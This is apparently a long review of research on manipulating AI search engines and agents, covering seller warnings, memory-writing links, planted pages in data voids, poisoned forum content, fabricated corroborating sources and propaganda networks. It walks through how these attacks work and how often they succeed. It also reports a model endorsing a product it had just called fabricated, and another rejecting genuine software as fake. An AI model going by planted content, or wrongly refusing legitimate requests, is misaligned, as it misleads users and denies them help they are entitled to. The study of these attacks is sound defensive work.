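The researchers tested this with beauty products, food supplements, job advertisements and rental listings. Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ranked lists of seven items, and the researchers recorded how often the target reached the top two. In this study too, the researchers gave the models the text directly. They wrote the search result themselves and inserted it into the context instead of planting pages on the web.

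The effect depended on the model and on where the text appeared. A warning about the substance, placed in the user's message before the listings, made almost every model favour the target more, for almost every type of listing. The same warning as a search result after the listings also worked on the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most types of listing, but on GPT-5.4 and the Grok models it tended to have no effect or to make them favour the target less. Without any warning, the assurance had little effect, so a seller would risk little by trying it.

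In a separate test, Davidson and colleagues let the models decide whether to search for the unknown word. The stronger model from each company searched more often than the weaker one, and the models most easily influenced by the search result were also among the most likely to search. Whether a commercial search engine would return the planted page remains untested.

When the researchers asked directly whether the substances and warnings were real, most models almost always recognised them as fake, but they almost never called them manipulation while ranking the listings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 described the warning as fabricated and promoted the product anyway. Telling agents to distrust unfamiliar terms wouldn't solve the problem, because the models were poor at distinguishing the invented concepts from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. They scored between 0.56 and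 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When every seller attacks

If manipulation works for one seller, its competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four competing products and varied how many of the sellers attacked. A seller did better by attacking than by holding back, however many others were already attacking. But as more sellers attacked, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several sellers attacked at once.

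This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, gives a mathematical version with two sellers who share a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to β, because users trust the answers less. Each seller can expect one of four payoffs:

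- R = 1/2 if both hold back
- T = 1/2 + p/2 − c for a seller who attacks alone
- S = (1 − p)/2 for a seller who holds back while the other attacks
- Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both attack

Suppose that attacks succeed 60% of the time and cost 0.05, and that the market shrinks by half when both succeed. The payoffs are then as follows, with the chair retailer's first.

| | Competitor holds back | Competitor attacks |
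|---|---|---|
| **Retailer holds back** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| **Retailer attacks** | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.36 |

If the competitor doesn't attack, the retailer gets 0.75 by attacking and 0.50 by not attacking. If the competitor attacks, the retailer gets 0.36 by attacking and 0.20 by not attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the competitor, so both attack and get 0.36, although each would get 0.50 if neither attacked.

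Sellers who meet again and again may still hold back, because an attack today can provoke attacks later. Let δ be the value that a seller places on next period's profit relative to this period's. If one attack leads to permanent attacks by both sides, holding back is worth R/(1 − δ) in total and attacking is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

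In the example, this threshold is 0.25/0.39, or 0.64. If the competitor instead retaliates once and then stops, the deterrent is weaker and the threshold rises to 1 − 2c/p, or 0.83.

Restraint is easier when attacks cost more, especially if the attacker has to keep paying. If attacks in the example were free, the threshold under permanent retaliation would be 0.77. A cost of 0.05 in every period lowers it to 0.64, but the same cost paid once, when the seller writes the text, lowers it only to 0.74. A one-time cost is probably closer to reality, since leaving a hidden sentence on a page costs almost nothing.

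Hu also shows that a partly successful defence can backfire. If attacks in the example succeeded 90% of the time, the threshold would be 0.61, because permanent conflict would be so damaging. A defence that cut the success rate to 60% would raise the threshold to 0.64, so sellers with a δ of 0.62 would hold back before the defence and attack after it. Cutting the success rate to 10% would work, because the expected gain from an attack would then only equal its cost. This assumes that the cost is fixed. If weaker attacks cost less, they can remain worthwhile even when they seldom succeed.

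The model probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Most established companies value next month's profit almost as much as this month's, so their δ would be well above all of these thresholds. But in the model, each seller can see whether the other has attacked. In practice, a competitor can't easily detect a hidden instruction on an unrelated page, and may not be able to tell an attack from a normal change in the engine's answers. Hu acknowledges that such uncertainty would make cooperation harder. Cooperation would also be harder with many sellers, some of whom expect to leave the market soon.

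### Attempts to write a preference into memory

Companies are already trying to manipulate the preferences of the public's AI assistants with "Summarize with AI" buttons, which send a visitor's assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source. In February 2026, Microsoft reported roughly 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, including one company that sold security products.

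The request is in the link's address, which visitors can see by hovering over the button but seldom check. Most of the examples Microsoft published are requests for the assistant to treat a site as an authority on a subject such as health or personal finance. The most aggressive requests were meant to make the assistant store whole passages of advertising, including lists of product features.

Companies don't need technical skill to do this, and the cost of the attack, in Hu's terms, is close to zero. Microsoft traced the requests to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

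Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effects. Its researchers demonstrated the first step with a fictional website, which appeared in an assistant's list of saved memories after a click. Their example of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

There is some reason to think a saved entry would matter. In the study of agent advertisements, the same text generally influenced the ranking more in the user's message than in a search result. An assistant treats a saved memory as the user's own preference, so it might give the entry similar weight. However, Davidson and colleagues did not test memory, and an entry that names a trusted source is a weaker signal than a warning about illness.

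## False claims planted where chatbots search

Unlike most researchers who study preference manipulation, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, put his text on the open web. In February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He placed himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, but Claude was not.

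Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously. He got a similar result with an invented list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster made the same point with a nonexistent wristband called the Apollo-9.

Demonstrations like these show that planting a false claim can work, but not how often it does. They also depend on subjects that nobody else has written about.

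### Why an empty topic is cheap to fill

A data void is a topic on which so little reliable text exists that a few planted pages can dominate search results. Hot-dog eating among technology journalists was an extreme case. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the subject.

A void raises every factor in Martinez's identity for the chance of a citation. The model learned nothing about the subject in training, so the engine is more likely to search. The planted page then competes with few other pages for a place in the context, and later for a citation. The model also has nothing to check the claim against. It could still warn the user that the claim comes from a single personal website, as some of the answers about hot dogs did.

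Once news outlets had covered the contest, a search for it could return articles that described it as a hoax, which gave a model something to check the claim against. On 25 February, an anonymous reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on a security expert's blog, pasted in an answer from Grok that described Germain's page as deliberately fake. One comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with models using that coverage.

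The correction was incomplete, and Grok's answer still began by calling Germain the reigning, if self-proclaimed, champion. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival page that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but a chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes this mainly to the pages that had accumulated about his claim, including a BBC article that repeated it to debunk it. During the same interview, the host searched for the hula-hooping police and got an AI Overview that described them as real.

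### Cited, repeated and endorsed

An answer cites a planted page when it links to the page. It repeats the page when it includes the page's invented details, with or without a link. It endorses the claim when it presents the claim as something the user should believe or act on, for example by recommending the wristband.

An answer could cite Germain's page, and perhaps repeat its claims, without misleading anyone if it called the page a joke. The studies below count different outcomes, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

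### Ten invented topics on ten platforms

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University ran the largest test on the live web (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions to see which sites the tools cite. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

The researchers then invented ten harmless topics, including a soymilk shop, a theme park and a television show. They published one post about each topic on YouTube and on each of two Chinese sites. Every post contained made-up names or figures so the researchers could trace its influence on an answer. Every day for a week, they asked all ten tools three questions about each topic, which produced 2,100 answers. Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) repeated an invented detail.

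Citation rates by topic ranged from 58.1% for a photography project to zero for a scented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread. The overall rate is probably higher than is typical for posts of this kind, because the researchers chose the three platforms that had worked best in an earlier test.

Liu and colleagues do not separate the 2,100 answers into those from Chinese and English-language tools, but their earlier test allows a comparison. It used an invented piece of engineering, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks. The table gives the rates for each tool from the day it first cited a planted post.

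| Tool | Main language | Answers | Cited a planted post | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | English | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | English | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | English | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | English | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | Chinese | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Doubao | Chinese | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | Chinese | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | Chinese | 25 | 64% | 48% |
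| Qwen | Chinese | None | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | None | Never | Never |

In their combined answers, the four Chinese tools that cited the posts did so 75% of the time and repeated an invented detail 53% of the time. The English-language tools cited the posts 54% of the time and repeated an invented detail 18% of the time. Without Grok, those figures fall to 40% and 5%, so ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's tool often cited the planted posts but seldom repeated their invented details.

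The Chinese tools' higher rates may reflect easier access to the posts, not just greater susceptibility to false claims. Seven of the nine publishing platforms in this test were Chinese. Ownership may also contribute. Doubao drew 25.9% of its citations from sites connected to its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share that other tools drew from the same sites. The rates also exclude two of the six Chinese tools, which never cited the posts about the protocol.

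The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons, the researchers published matched articles about a little-known travel destination on a site that chatbots often cite and on one they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. The best result for the other sites took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog were not cited within a week.

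The researchers deleted all the posts after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol when the test ended four days later.

They also paid a commercial optimiser $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The firm published 13 posts within half an hour of payment. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. A single purchase aimed at one tool is weak evidence of what such firms usually achieve, but it shows how cheap an attempt can be.

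### Five ways to find or make a void

Germain's small website succeeded in a day, while the researchers' blog failed with 40 posts. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, because they varied both the kind of site and the kind of data void. They drafted 90 ideas for false claims, discarded those that were risky or did not target a real data void, and kept 56. The ideas followed five strategies that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had described for conventional search engines.

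| Strategy | How the void arises | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | An event is too recent for good coverage | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red |
| New term | Nobody else uses the phrase | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where tracking is switched off |
| Outdated term | Reliable sources have stopped using the phrase | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, now a form of emotional security for pregnant women |
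| Fragmented concept | An unusual phrase separates a topic from its normal coverage | "Dual-proof login" instead of two-factor authentication |
| Loaded question | Reliable sources haven't addressed the false premise | Why governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

The researchers published one page for each of the 56 claims. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers. The planted page showed up in 156 of them, or 31.0%. In 144 cases the answer cited the page, in five it repeated the page's content without a link, and in seven the page appeared only in a list of sources.

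The success rate depended heavily on where the page was: 56% for pages on an established site that other sites linked to, 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero for pages on new sites that they left search engines to discover. A page in a void has no competition, but the search engine must still have indexed it. Germain's site was presumably already indexed.

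The style of the page seemed to matter much less. All but ten of the pages contained the statistics, references and early summary that advice on GEO recommends. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the data ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds of success. With only ten plainer pages, a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Good presentation may add little when no other source answers the question.

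The odds of success were about 3.6 times the average for claims attached to breaking news and 0.3 times the average for loaded questions. Guerra and colleagues suggest that models favour recent pages and that conspiratorial questions make them more cautious, but the study did not test either explanation.

Sceptical questions led to the planted page 28% of the time, compared with 31% for neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings. Among answers that cited or repeated the planted content, 41% expressed doubt when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Of all 504 answers, 109 (22%) passed on planted content with no warning. That figure is a better guide to the harm than 31%, although passing on content without a warning is weaker than recommending it.

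All these rates are for questions that already contain the planted words. In the study's example, a parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. The parent must already have heard of Ulvexa, perhaps in an online forum. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children may never encounter the planted page, and the study did not test such questions. The same limit applies to Germain's stunt, since few people who hadn't heard of it would ask about hot dogs and journalists.

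### A sentence on a page that agents already read

Someone who wants to reach people asking ordinary questions has to write about topics that others have already covered. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines one way to reach them, through deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources. The researchers found that an agent's searches on a topic often return the same few pages, however the user words the question. Anyone can add to many of these pages, such as Reddit threads.

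Researchers used 176 questions in 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps, and invented something to promote in each, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca for questions about Mexican food near Austin. Without posting anything online, they used software to intercept the search results of three open research systems and add about 13 words to the excerpt from one chosen page whenever that page came up.

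| System | Agent received the planted words | Report cited the page | Report named the invented thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% |

Citations were again more common than mentions. Co-STORM cited the altered page whenever it received that page, but named the invented thing in only half of those reports. In a harder version of the test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete threads from three pages. The planted text then made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, but 18% to 31% of the reports still named the invented thing.

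These rates apply only if moderators leave the comment up and the search engine picks it up. The rates in the main test also depend on the comment appearing in the short excerpt, and a real comment deep in a long thread might never appear there. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial agents without polluting the live web, so they counted citations instead. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that OpenAI's agent is much less exposed to this attack.

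After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist. The rate was lower than in the main test, mostly because the questions were more varied and the altered pages came up less often.

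### When the answer recommends the planted product

A report can name Sol Azteca without recommending it. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested old spam techniques, measured recommendations directly. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for the attacker to promote in each. They then took ten real search results per request and replaced one or three of them with fabricated pages. An attack counted as a success only if another model judged that the final answer recommended the brand.

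The success rate averaged 13.4% across 13 models, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It depended as much on the type of fabrication as on the model.

| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A search excerpt that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
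| Hidden statements of supposed fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page posing as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Most current models apparently recognise a command hidden in a page and ignore it. They are worse at judging whether sources that agree are independent. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the claim 39% of the time when given one page from a set of agreeing sources, 55% when given two, and 77% when given three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. Checking a claim against a second source is normally good practice, but it gives false assurance when the same person wrote both.

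The planted pages could also influence an answer that did not recommend the brand. Chen and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, compared with the answer given without planted pages. Among failed attacks in which the pages cited one another, 15.0% of answers still moved by at least 0.3.

Claude also rejected real software, which qualifies its perfect score. The researchers separately tested add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent open-source AI assistant, where endorsing an add-on meant telling the user to install it. When all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave sound answers in all ten. When the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude refused every time and GPT-5.4-mini supplied the installation command every time.

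GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed almost nothing in the main test. Chen and colleagues observed that GPT models searched little and seemed to rely on what they already knew, which may explain the reversal. Relying on prior knowledge would protect a model from a fake brand of a familiar product but leave it exposed on software too new for its training data. If so, a model's good record on established topics is a poor guide to how it will behave on topics its training data doesn't cover.

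### From invented topics to contested ones

Germain told Scientific American that chatbots are reliable on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree. Many important questions fall between that kind of knowledge and the hot-dog contest, because they have plenty of sources but those sources disagree.

In the most direct comparison on the live web, Liu and colleagues planted posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol and about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a question people already argue about. The posts on programmers cited an invented report with a precise figure for how much of junior developers' work AI can do. Only three of the ten tools ever cited those posts. If the week's 1,004 answers divided evenly among the three topics in the test, about 5% of the answers on programmers cited a planted post, compared with about 39% for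 the protocol. About 1% of the answers on programmers repeated an invented detail, compared with about 20% for the protocol.

The remaining topic was an invented ergonomic keyboard. Nothing about it existed online beforehand, yet only about 9% of answers cited the posts and 1% repeated their details. Because the keyboard market is crowded, a question about whether to buy it probably brought up reviews of real keyboards, so the posts' influence depends on how much the engine finds for the whole question, not only for the invented name. But there was only one topic of each kind, so the differences could also come from the topics themselves.

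Guerra and colleagues tested only one claim tied to a heavily covered story, the Jeffrey Epstein case, and it appeared in one of nine answers. They treat this result as an anecdote and consider the comparison between topics with no existing coverage and well-covered ones unresolved.

The simulations look less reassuring, because the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested named invented restaurants and antivirus programs in a fifth to a third of reports, even though they had real ones to write about. In the test of endorsement, at least seven of the ten search results were genuine. Competing sources therefore don't neutralise a planted claim once it has reached the model.

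Part of the explanation is that these claims seldom contradicted anything. A list of good restaurants in Austin can always take one more name, and no genuine source will state that Sol Azteca doesn't exist. Consistent with this, agents that received the planted words named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Many sources would explicitly contradict a claim that a well-known vaccine is dangerous, but none of the four studies tested a claim of that kind. The two teams that published on the live web avoided such subjects so they wouldn't mislead real people.

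The simulations also leave out much of the difficulty of getting planted pages into search results. If such pages reached the top results for one in 20 ordinary shopping questions, Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate of 31.4% would fall to 1.6% across all those questions. Nobody has measured the true proportion, and it must vary greatly between topics. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the one-sided documents that shifted answers made up nearly a fifth of a topic's documents on average, a large share to achieve on a subject that thousands of people write about.

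The results on invented topics are therefore probably close to an upper limit for contested ones, at least when users ask in ordinary words. A campaigner can try to change the words people search with. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of a sexual misconduct scandal at the Vatican in 2018, when searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate sets of pages. A new slogan, or a detail that no reliable source has addressed, can likewise create a small void within a widely covered subject, and some researchers attribute propaganda in chatbots' answers to such voids. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, however, neither new terms nor fragmented concepts did significantly better than average. Both methods also work only on people who have already picked up the campaigner's vocabulary.

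## Propaganda networks and the dispute over their effect on chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in bulk. It is the best-known campaign that researchers suspect of publishing content for language models. Chatbots sometimes cite its pages, but researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat its false claims and whether the network causes them to.

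The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day (Mind Matters). The group thought its estimates were probably too low because its sample had left out some of the most active sites (The Daily Declaration, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sites as aggregators that translate stories from other pro-Kremlin sources in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

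Few people read these sites, which are awkward to use and lack basic features such as a search function. The American Sunlight Project inferred from the large volume of text and the small readership that the sites were intended for the crawlers that collect text for training and search. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for the practice.

The claim that the network is grooming chatbots combines four premises:

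1. The network's operators intend to reach language models.
2. Developers collect the network's text for training, or engines retrieve it.
3. Chatbots repeat the network's false claims.
4. They repeat those claims because the network published them.

People often present evidence for one premise as evidence for all of them. For example, a network could influence models without its operators intending it, and a chatbot could repeat a claim that the network had copied from another source.

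### Whether the network writes for machines

The lack of readers suggests that the operators aren't trying to build an audience, but it doesn't show what their motive is. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor whose funders judge it by the number of articles it publishes might also produce millions that nobody reads.

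The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is more confident. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of some models. DFRLab found that two files on the network's English-language site help crawlers collect the whole site quickly: robots.txt, which tells crawlers where they may go, and the sitemap, which lists the site's pages. But ordinary publishers provide these files too, because they want search engines to find their pages.

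Some press coverage, such as *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* (Maxwell, 2025), reported as fact that Russian propaganda mills had switched from targeting human readers to targeting AI models. This inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The other premises don't depend on it, since a false story has the same effect on a model whatever its publisher intended.

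### What the Common Crawl audit shows

DFRLab looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

That is a thousandfold increase, but each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages. Even if a single release contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up one page in 50,000. The share could be much larger on a narrow subject. If only 200 archived pages discussed an alleged weapons laboratory and 150 of them came from the network, a model trained on the archive would learn about the laboratory mostly from propaganda.

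Any developer who uses that release can access an archived page, but the page's presence doesn't show that a developer trained a model on it, because developers select from the archive. Meta, for example, removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training, which might remove much of a network that consists largely of copies.

To find out what a model had absorbed, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it could continue the text. The results varied:

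- **RT.** The model reproduced a January 2023 article by this Russian state broadcaster almost word for word. The article made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- **Doppelgänger.** The model reproduced nothing from a website belonging to this Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
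- **Glassbridge.** The model reproduced none of the articles tested from this network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms. The pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies were empty. Press releases on the same sites didn't need the script, and the model reproduced one of them almost exactly.

DFRLab could not run this test on the Pravda network because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The audit found Pravda articles in an archive and an RT article in a model, but no Pravda articles in a model. DFRLab's statement that the archived material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is a prediction.

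Even a successful completion shows only that the model has learned the text. A model that can recite RT's article may also have learned from articles that debunk it, and a chatbot built on that model could still reject the article's claim when asked about it.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

The most quoted figure in the dispute comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity, Le Chat, Pi and You.com with prompts about 15 false stories that the network had spread.

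In one prompt, the auditors asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. One gave a reason for the ban and cited three of the propaganda network's articles. Across the whole audit, seven chatbots cited the propaganda network's sites directly.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also accuse it of using obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and of counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a post on a critic's personal blog, flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it wrote its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question.

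For their own audit, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 English-language prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. The researchers read every answer and recorded whether it supported the false claim and whether it linked to a Pravda site. They found that 21 answers (5%) supported the claim and 34 (8%) contained a link.

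The type of prompt made a clear difference to the links. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the rates were as follows.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers that linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims that reputable media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

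The narrow prompts that led to links were about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and used details that appeared only in Pravda's stories. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced links for all types of prompt. Because links appeared only for obscure claims, the researchers attribute them to data voids, where a chatbot has little else to retrieve.

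But the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues don't report how many of the 21 supporting answers came from NewsGuard's prompts. Even if all of them did, the rate for those prompts would be 21 out of 160, or 13%, still well below 33%. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later audit left out, and it may have judged answers more strictly. Developers also had several weeks to respond to NewsGuard's findings, and publicity about the false stories gave chatbots better pages to retrieve. In an informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social story and another of NewsGuard's examples and linked to fact-checkers.

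The later audit also has weaknesses, and its researchers call it preliminary. Its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, three of them broad. Results also varied widely between chatbots, which is not visible in the average. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, accounting for 14 of the 21 supporting answers. The other three chatbots together supported it in about 2% of theirs.

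Almost all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. The claims in the other 17 could have come from the models' weights or from other websites, and counting Pravda links can't show which.

Of the 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site without supporting the claim, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which might lead a user to think the claim was still in dispute.

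### The Demos study of a different operation

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, which moved the argument from the volume of propaganda to the design of web pages. The paper tests the Foundation to Battle Injustice rather than the Pravda network. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

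The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, as Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported for Euronews. One claim was that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, produced 3,000 answers:

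- 16.6% served the operation's purpose, by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions.
- 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

The first two figures should stay separate, because leaving out the sanctions is a different failing from endorsing the claim. Adding the figures together would make it seem that nearly half the answers spread propaganda.

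All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, used one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat. OpenAI replied that it had since retired this model, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral said that the test used a raw model with fewer safeguards than its finished product. The results may therefore not apply to the chatbots that most people use.

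The study's argument about intent rests partly on the websites' technical settings. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 98% of the pages the team examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The setting "max-snippet:-1" lets search engines show an excerpt of any length. According to flyingpenguin, the team treated it as a strong sign of deliberate targeting, although a common WordPress plugin adds it automatically. Nilsson-Julien's article and Maxwell's article in Gizmodo also have the setting, so it can't distinguish a propaganda site from an ordinary news site.

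flyingpenguin also objects that the researchers did not separate what the models retrieved from what they remembered from training. This is a fair criticism of answers without links. It is weaker for answers with them, because Miller reports 437 different links to the operation's content across a group of related sites. A model could invent an address or recall one from training, but retrieval is the more likely explanation for so many.

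The links also show how an operation that republishes its own claims can make one source look like several that agree. Chen and colleagues found that fabricated pages that agreed with one another influenced models more than a single page did.

### How questions change the result

The clearest evidence that a query's wording affects how often chatbots cite Russian sources comes from comparisons within a single study. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, tested 300 queries in five languages for an October 2025 report. It found content attributed to the Russian state in just over 10% of answers to neutral queries and almost a quarter of answers to queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views. The rate also varied by subject. According to The Insider, answers cited Russian sources 28.5% of the time on Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but 10% of the time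 or less on war crimes or refugees.

These figures measure how often answers cite propaganda sites, and an answer can cite a site to debunk it. The same caution applies to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The memo reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most answers about international conflicts. Its count covers material aligned with the interests of US adversaries generally, a much broader category than false stories from one network.

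Three other tests from 2026 used very different questions. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a system that generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, their summary published in December, reports that answers matched propaganda narratives less than 10% of the time even when the questions came from those narratives, and less often still when the questions came from ordinary news.

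In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, using a neutral and a leading question for each story. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

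| Study | Source of the questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories | Repeated the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, broad and narrow | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from one operation | Served the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda narratives | Matched the narrative | Under 10% |
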